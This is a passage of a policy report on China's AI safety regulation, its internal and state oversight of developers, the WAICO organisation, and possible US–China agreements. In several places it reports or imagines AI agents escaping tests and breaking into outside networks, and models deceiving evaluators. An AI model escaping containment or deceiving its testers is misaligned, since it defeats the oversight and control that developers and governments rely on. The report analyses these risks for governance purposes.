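2. Staff prepare for the filing by testing the model against Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national safety standard for generative AI. Its numbers go back to a 2024 version, which asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 percent of the ones it should.
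3. The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data. Officials then test the model themselves. In 2024, the Financial Times reported that they asked about politically sensitive subjects and that one company failed at first without a clear explanation.
4. The provincial office passes the file to Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the company can launch the product and must display its filing number.
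5. After the launch, the company labels the output and handles complaints. If the model produces illegal content, the company must remove it, retrain the model or take other steps to stop a repeat, and report the matter to the authorities.

Officials are much more likely to find a forbidden answer about Chinese politics than to find the three escapes. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of these requires the company to test whether the model can break out of a computer.

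If the model reached another company's network and did serious damage there, China's rules on cybersecurity incidents would apply. Since November 2025, companies have had to report major incidents within four hours, far sooner than California's usual 15 days. But the report would come only after the damage, and the company could keep the escapes themselves secret, much as it could under the White House Accord.

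The CAC could fix this more easily than most governments because it already tests models before release and could add questions about hacking or biology to the standard without a new law. The 2023 measures exempt models that companies use only internally, so extending the tests to those models would be harder.

### Who checks safety inside a Chinese developer?

The generative AI measures make providers responsible for their content, and the recommendation rules require companies to have staff and procedures for algorithm security, ethics reviews and emergencies. These staff work for management. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a new safety department in 2026. Such a department may be good, but it is the second line in the three lines model, so it isn't an independent check.

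Ethics committees come closer to being independent watchdogs. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, an organisation doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a committee of at least seven people, including someone from outside. The organisation must let the committee work independently, and the committee can reject a project or suspend one it has already approved. Some systems need a second review by outside experts, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety.

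On paper, that is more power than the Accord gives anyone inside an American developer. But the employer picks the committee's members and pays its costs, and nobody has published a case in which such a committee delayed a leading Chinese model. The measures were also written for research ethics across all the sciences, including medicine, so a committee may be better prepared to review an experiment on volunteers than to assess a model's ability to hack.

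Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, which have no close Western equivalent. The Party's rules call for one wherever three or more members work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before management makes them. Most leading Chinese AI developers are private, and in a private company the committee's formal job is to guide the company towards Party policy and see that it obeys the law. A committee could give a worried engineer another way to reach officials, but there is hardly any public evidence on whether these committees deal with model safety.

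The state can also buy a seat on a company's board. In 2021, a company backed by state investors took a 1 percent stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video apps, so the state probably cared more about content than about dangerous models.

The regulator has the strongest powers. Under the 2023 measures, a provider has to cooperate with inspections, explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and supply technical help. Officials must keep what they learn confidential.

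| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can stop | Independent of the company? | Independent of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety department | Management | Whatever management allows | No | Largely |
| Ethics committee | The company | Research that it rejects | Partly | Partly |
| Party committee | Party members and higher Party bodies | Nothing formally, in a private company | Partly | No |
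| CAC | The government | The launch of a public service | Yes | No |

### Promises the companies made themselves

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They included DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up teams to manage risk, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about their safety work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these didn't include a promise to stop developing a model whose risks the company couldn't control.

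*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a state research academy involved in that work, described defences for AI as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult. It called for a common plan of action for companies.

Some developers have since accepted slightly slower releases or slightly less capable models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot made its Kimi model less useful for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

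Concordia AI also runs its own tests of frontier models, which makes it one of the few outside evaluators in China. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold. An outside group that can publish such results is useful, but Concordia has nothing like METR's position inside Anthropic.

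### Can state access replace independence?

By the standards used for Western companies, only the CAC is clearly independent of the developers. One could reasonably argue that this is enough. Western reformers want evaluators who don't depend on the company for access or money, and an authority that can act on what they find. A Chinese regulator already meets both demands, because it doesn't need the company's invitation, holds no shares in it and can stop a launch.

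China's internet regulator, the CAC, has also shown that it will punish a large company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion for misusing data, and fined the chairman and president personally. California's penalties under SB 53 are far smaller. A Chinese developer would almost certainly obey a direct order to stop training a model.

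This addresses the first of the two incentive problems, in which a company rushes because it loses out by waiting, but not the second, because the state has its own reasons to hurry. The government that would have to stop a dangerous model is also promoting AI throughout the economy. If its leaders wanted a risky model for the army, no court, newspaper or opposition party could make them explain themselves.

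State access also works badly when officials don't want to hear the news. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When doctors in Wuhan began to see a new pneumonia in December 2019, local officials kept cases out of the system, The New York Times reported the following March. Police reprimanded one doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. The central government learned of the outbreak late, although it was legally entitled to the information.

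A tester in Hangzhou could face something similar if her city had staked its reputation on her employer. She would have fewer ways to bypass her superiors than an American tester, since censors can remove a news story and an open letter from employees would be risky. State access can therefore replace independence when the leadership already worries about a danger and local officials have no reason to hide it. It is a much weaker substitute when the bad news is about a project the leadership wants.

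Because the Chinese state has control over AI developers, Beijing could quickly carry out a promise made in an international agreement, while an American president might need Congress to act first. But foreign governments would have to take Beijing's word that it had done so.

### What Beijing asks for abroad

China's demands have changed little since October 2023, when Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative. It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and equal rights for all countries to develop the technology. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a fairly direct reference to American export controls.

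The Foreign Ministry repeated most of this when reporters asked about the American warnings of September 2026. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, wanted the UN to play the main role and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) also quoted his call to strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control". A day earlier, the ministry had condemned "fear-mongering" in response to claims that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Beijing acknowledged the risk but rejected Amodei's picture of democracies setting terms for everyone else.

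An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, has proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI, as Concordia AI reported in issue 24. China also voted for the UN's scientific panel, which the United States opposed.

This position suits China because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them care more about getting AI than about restraining it. The complaint is also fair, since earlier initiatives outside the UN left most countries out.

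### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious move has been to start its own body. In a speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) described a June white paper in which the government welcomed every country to join.

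Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Serbia, Cuba and Belarus. According to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

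The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications group of mostly post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Six of those states have joined WAICO.

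None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a developer, certify a regulator or punish a member. It would be among the weaker of the global bodies that researchers have proposed, alongside those that share knowledge and set standards. Whether other countries trust it will depend a good deal on how it makes decisions, and the ministry's announcement doesn't explain the voting rules.

WAICO is also still being set up. China's legislature approved its founding agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, Guo said at a press conference (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). He promised to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and helping countries of the Global South build their own abilities.

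A member without a frontier developer might get training for its officials, free models it can adapt, and help with standards, which could be worth more to it than a seat at another summit. If many members adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them, and those countries may be slower to accept rules written in London or Washington.

WAICO fits awkwardly with Beijing's other demands. China wants the UN to lead, but Caixin Global describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. Chinese officials can reply that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, that any country may join, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), presented WAICO as a remedy for governance that is fragmented and gives developing countries too little say. But adding an organisation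 with no Western members may well make the fragmentation worse.

### How analysts read these aims

The main evidence that China's concern about AI risk is sincere comes from the views of its experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the group that founded China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes and concluded that the group's experts appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risk. It also judged that safety was a lower policy priority than economic growth.

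Chinese scholars have written about the worst cases in some detail. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Communist Party's Central Party School, used Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster. He wanted safety thresholds, planning for worst cases and backup systems that tolerate failure, and he complained that existing research paid too little attention to who creates the risk. Concordia AI reported in its issue 23 that an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned of two dangers together, humans losing control of AI and great powers misjudging each other.

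Western readers can still misunderstand the official vocabulary. For years, Chinese leaders promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. It found the first hint of frontier safety concerns in ethical norms that a government expert committee published in September 2021. The latest framework is clearer about these concerns, because it describes models deceiving evaluators and escaping from tests. But an official who promises human control may still be thinking of the Party's control over what people read.

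In the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's main fear was social disorder, and that the leadership worried less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. China's binding rules support her reading, since most of them deal with public opinion and content. By December, she wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

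Others see a contest over who writes the rules. Caixin Global linked WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards and AI infrastructure. Lim argued in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) that China wants an equal seat where countries set the standards. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

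China's wish for relief from export controls appears in its safety framework. TC260's list of risks to AI's computing infrastructure includes countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts WAICO's open, development-minded approach with an American one centred on export controls. If an international body adopted China's definition of AI safety, it would have to treat Washington's chip restrictions as a safety problem to solve.

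These motives can coexist, and arms control has always attracted governments that wanted both safety and advantage. What Beijing imposes on its own companies will be stronger evidence. SCSP (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, and China's binding rules set no limit on how capable a model may become. A rule that made developers test unreleased models for escape and report the results to the CAC would be good evidence of sincere concern, because it would slow them down and win Beijing no votes at the UN.

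## Could the United States and China share one regime?

By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had no shared rules for developers and no common inspectors. Whether these contacts could grow into a shared regime depends partly on what the two governments have promised, and those promises are less clear than news headlines suggest.

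### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They didn't announce another round of talks while Biden was in office.

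Biden and Xi had more success with a narrower subject. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, but it is still their clearest promise about what AI may not do.

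AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the limited release of Mythos had helped create momentum for safety talks. The Wire China reported that American media had listed three planned topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

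The Beijing summit produced intentions but, as The Next Web pointed out, no signed text. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. His source was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American negotiator on AI. Trump was vaguer when reporters asked what guardrails he had discussed with Xi, answering, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

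Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September, during talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

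Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

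EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He can hold both positions if he sees guardrails as an understanding between two governments, with no outside body to interpret or enforce it. That view would allow a deal with Beijing but leave very little room for a global regulator.

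Little of what the two sides announced was visibly working by early December. On 11 November, Bessent described the incident channel as still under development, and did not give a start date or explain how alerts would work (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). The AI dialogue was supposed to meet in November, but neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, so it is unclear whether it did.

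Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their officials still have tariff cuts to settle, and a trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so the leaders will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. The meeting could realistically produce a start date for the channel and a definition of an incident. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

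### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments publish their own accounts of each meeting, and the differences show which promises each is prepared to own.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York talks, September | A proposed system for reporting AI incidents | A discussion of issues "relating to AI" |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
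| Next session of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| Guardrails, Shenzhen | At least minimum guardrails, undefined | Coordination against AI safety risks |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | No mention; AI must stay under human control |

In their September announcements, the US and Chinese governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results.

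The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government called it AI the next day. The difference would hardly matter in an urgent message about an escaped agent, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a lawyer could argue that a limit on superintelligence doesn't apply to any existing model.

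The Shenzhen accounts differ in substance. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's position and doesn't say that Trump accepted it. It also doesn't mention minimum guardrails, military AI or the incident channel. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account recorded Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence but described no specific safety mechanism.

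Bessent, by contrast, counted the military agreement among the major achievements of the trip. Beijing may have left it out because it didn't want to publicly restrict its army, or because it thought the Lima statement already covered the most important case. Or Bessent may have made a friendly conversation sound like a commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. If Washington later accused China of breaking the pledge, Beijing could deny having made it, and nothing in its account of the meeting would contradict that denial.

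### What each government wants from the talks

Bessent bases his case for talks on dangers that threaten both countries. He told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that he and He Lifeng had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought Beijing had underestimated its own open-source models. He said Beijing changed its mind partly because the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

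Bessent has been equally open about wanting the United States to stay ahead. In May he said he doubted there would be talks if China were leading, and that he wanted "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" in the result, Lawder reported. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026)). In July he threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)). An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants early warning of Chinese accidents and also wants China to stay in second place.

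Brown reported that China's spy chief had warned that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government. To Beijing, a flood of convincing fake videos about the Communist Party might be a serious AI incident. The US government would probably regard many such videos as protected speech and not want to warn China about them, let alone stop them. The two sides can avoid this dispute by limiting the channel to loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats, but they will have to put that limit in writing.

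### The arguments for and against a deal

Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing while continuing to deny it advanced chips. His company, Anthropic, released a report during the Beijing summit, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models. It warned that Chinese developers could get within a few months of American ones by exploiting loopholes in export controls, using computing power abroad and distilling American models, which means training a model on a better model's output.

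The United States can consistently negotiate with China while withholding chips from it if a lead is what lets a country be cautious. A country that is a year ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can spend six months on safety and still be in front. A lead may also give the other side a reason to negotiate. But China can reason the same way. A slowdown agreed now would keep it in second place, so it has a motive to wait until it catches up. By then Washington would be the one that felt cornered, so there may never be a time when an agreement suits both countries.

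The AI company employees who wrote to Washington in July avoided this problem by asking only for work on tools to pace AI, which can begin before anyone decides whether China can be trusted. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has also advised the government to prepare for verification. This seems like good advice even for people who expect negotiations to fail, because the slowest methods take years to develop and some, such as location checks on chips, would be useful without a treaty. The main risk is that American and Chinese engineers working on these tools together would learn about each other's security, so they may have to do much of the early work separately.

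David Sacks would rather get commitments from the companies than wait for a treaty. Speed is the best argument for his view, since the White House Accord took days to arrange and arms control treaties often take years. But no Chinese company signed the Accord, so it does nothing to ease American fears of Chinese developers.

Governments have sometimes coordinated without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and invited Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads without agreeing on inspections, although American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Washington and Beijing could introduce matching rules for their own AI developers in the same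 way, with each free to stop if the other did. Parallel national rules look much more achievable in the near future than a common regulator.

#### Would China cheat?

Some critics expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. Semafor found that even supporters of a US-China channel on AI were wary of trusting China, while sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. It also found that the disagreement didn't divide neatly by party. A dialogue could backfire if American developers slowed down in full view of journalists and courts while a secret Chinese project continued.

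China's record on cyber espionage offers some evidence. In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The following year, the security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups it associated with China. But the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, so other causes, such as Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, must explain part of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal.

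Both sides of the argument can use this case. The agreement coincided with a period of better behaviour, when Washington was threatening sanctions and the two governments were on reasonable terms. It didn't survive the trade war, and it had no inspections that could have settled the accusations. The case suggests that a Chinese promise might hold for a while if breaking it had serious consequences, but that nobody should rely on such a promise to keep frontier AI safe.

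Beijing has grounds for similar doubts about Washington. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. A formal treaty would be more reassuring, but it would need two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Trump's personal diplomacy makes this worse. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but his term ends in January 2029.

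#### Is it the right race?

Other critics, such as Bauschard, think it is wrong to describe the problem as a race. Bessent gave them an argument, perhaps unintentionally, when he told Brown that Chinese models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, lacked guardrails and could be "imported anywhere in the world". If he is right, criminals could use a free Chinese model to attack a hospital in Ohio, no matter how good the best American model is.

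In November, Bessent argued that keeping the US lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He is partly right, because a stronger model can find a flaw before attackers do, but a hospital still has to install the fix. Bessent himself wanted the United States to put more effort into "resilience and defense" alongside developing better models. A country that leads in AI can still need its rival's cooperation to keep dangerous software out of criminals' hands.

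### The chip dispute

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to Bessent.

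On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen to discuss guardrails, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

In September, negotiators avoided the dispute by keeping chip controls out of the alert-system talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was sensible, because neither country needs more chips to send the other a warning. A deal to limit training would have to cover chips, though, because they largely determine what each country can train. China would presumably refuse to freeze its AI development while the United States kept it short of chips.

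The United States could also trade chips for inspections. It could license a batch to China on condition that they stayed in a data centre that inspectors could visit. China would get computing power, and the United States would learn what at least some of it was used for. But if China broke the deal after two years, it would still have the chips and could move them elsewhere.

Rented computing power would make a better reward for good behaviour than chips shipped to the customer, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer in minutes. The November measures, however, curb remote access. The Commerce Department had reason to do this, since a Chinese developer can train a frontier model on rented chips as well as on its own, and it is difficult to check who is behind a rental. Washington may still want to restore access for customers who accept monitoring.

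The offer gives the United States leverage only if China wants it. Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The DigiChina contributor described a split between Chinese AI firms, which want the computing power, and security officials, who will accept American chips only as a stopgap. If the security officials win, the United States will lose some of its leverage, and inspectors may one day have to track chips for which no American company has production records.

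China also has leverage. In 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many electronic and military products contain, and the supply was still in dispute at the Shenzhen summit. Trump may therefore end up exchanging chip licences for minerals or soybean purchases, in which case he couldn't offer those licences again in return for an agreement on AI safety.

American politics makes a concession harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned before the summit over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) describes a rift in Trump's cabinet over China policy. Bessent, who negotiates on AI safety, publicly acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes the chip rules, but played them down after the summit. The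 House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

### Four possible agreements, from easiest to hardest

#### Incident notices

Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose agents escape from a test at an American developer and break into the network of a power company in Guangdong:

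1. Engineers in Guangdong see an intrusion coming from American computers. The obvious suspect is the US military.
2. The developer realises that its agents are responsible and tells the US government.
3. Washington alerts Beijing through the channel, with the addresses the agents are using and instructions for blocking them.
4. Chinese engineers check these details against their own records. If they match, the power company can stop the agents, and the armed forces have less reason to retaliate.

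The second step is the most likely to fail. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its escaped agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. One government can't alert another until the company that caused the incident recognizes it, so an embedded evaluator who notices an escape on the first day would help China as well as the American public. The American government would also need a law or contract requiring the developer to report the incident to it.

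Incident notices require little trust, because the receiving country can check many of the details itself. But it has to consider that the sender might claim "our AI escaped" to excuse a deliberate attack. If the claim is true, the sender can make it more believable by sharing technical records early and helping to stop the damage.

The nuclear precedents are encouraging. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States and China later joined.

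A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel should connect technical staff who are on duty every day and exchange routine test messages, so that using it doesn't require a political decision. Berkowitz noted that the two governments still hadn't made clear which incidents would qualify. They could start with cases where a model gets into computers in the other country without permission.

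#### Shared testing methods

Both countries also benefit from knowing whether a model, whoever built it, can help someone make a biological weapon. Bessent said in November that the two countries planned to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. Any later limit on dangerous models would need a common way to measure how dangerous a model is.

This would require moderate trust, because good tests contain secrets. A detailed list of questions about biological weapons is dangerous, and developers shouldn't see test questions in advance. Officials could share a test's design and scoring method but keep the questions secret. They could also avoid revealing unreleased systems by each testing the same freely downloadable model and comparing results, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with one of Meta's models.

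Keeping dangerous models away from non-state groups, the subject of the protocol that Bessent described in May, would be harder than sharing tests. It would be a greater burden on China than on the United States, because most of the strongest freely downloadable models are Chinese. Open models are also part of what China offers developing countries. Beijing might accept a rule that developers test for hacking and biological risks before they release a model's weights, but a ban on releasing weights would seriously harm its interests.

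Accusations of spying can quickly end technical cooperation. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear materials. The programme stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. With the Nvidia scandal in the news, officials who want to compare AI tests are likely to face the same suspicion.

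#### Limits on military use

Neither government wants a machine to start a war that its leaders didn't choose. This strong shared interest explains why the Lima statement was possible when relations were poor. Such promises are easy to announce, but they rank third here because going further means agreeing on definitions and checking behaviour inside the armed forces.

Bessent's description of the Shenzhen agreement shows how difficult it is to define a shared rule. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A rule covering every decision would forbid ships from using the guns they already carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically when a human would react too slowly. If the rule covered only major actions, it might allow a drone to choose and kill a person without anyone's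 approval.

Human involvement can also mean very little. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of forty targets is involved but has little control. Inspectors would have great trouble checking for human involvement, because a drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

The United States and China would therefore have to rely mostly on each other's self-interest. That may be enough for nuclear weapons, where giving up human control brings little advantage and enormous danger. Self-interest is a much weaker safeguard for drones, because an army whose drones wait for human approval could lose to one whose drones don't. A realistic next step would be to extend the Lima statement to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, and to put the Shenzhen pledge in a text that both governments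 publish.

#### Limits on development

An agreement to slow or cap the development of more capable AI would do the most to reduce the risk of losing control of it, but it would also require the most trust. Each country would have to believe that the other wasn't secretly exceeding the limit, and most of the tools that could verify this aren't ready.

The shared interest is also less certain. Both governments would lose if an uncontrollable system did catastrophic damage, but to share a regime they would have to think this likely enough to give up some of the benefits of going faster. Trump has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that it would help China catch up. Bessent, asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, told Brown, "Well, then they should slow down." His answer leaves slowing down to the companies and doesn't commit the government to anything. China's latest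 safety framework warns about the loss of control but still ranks development first.

The two countries could start with a much smaller commitment than a general cap. Each government could promise that if a model escapes and does serious damage, the developer will stop training it until investigators understand what happened, and the government will tell the other country the cause. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily in July. The other country could check a pause at a named data centre more easily than a worldwide limit, because power use falls when a large training run stops. A dishonest developer could continue the work elsewhere, but it would gain little because the pause would be short.

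A broader limit would probably require leaders to change their beliefs. An accident that frightened both governments could cause this, just as Chernobyl led countries to agree to notify each other of nuclear accidents. So could separate tests by American and Chinese scientists that pointed to the same danger. The two governments would then have to settle the chip dispute in the same negotiation, because any cap on training would also preserve the gap between the two countries at the time it took effect.
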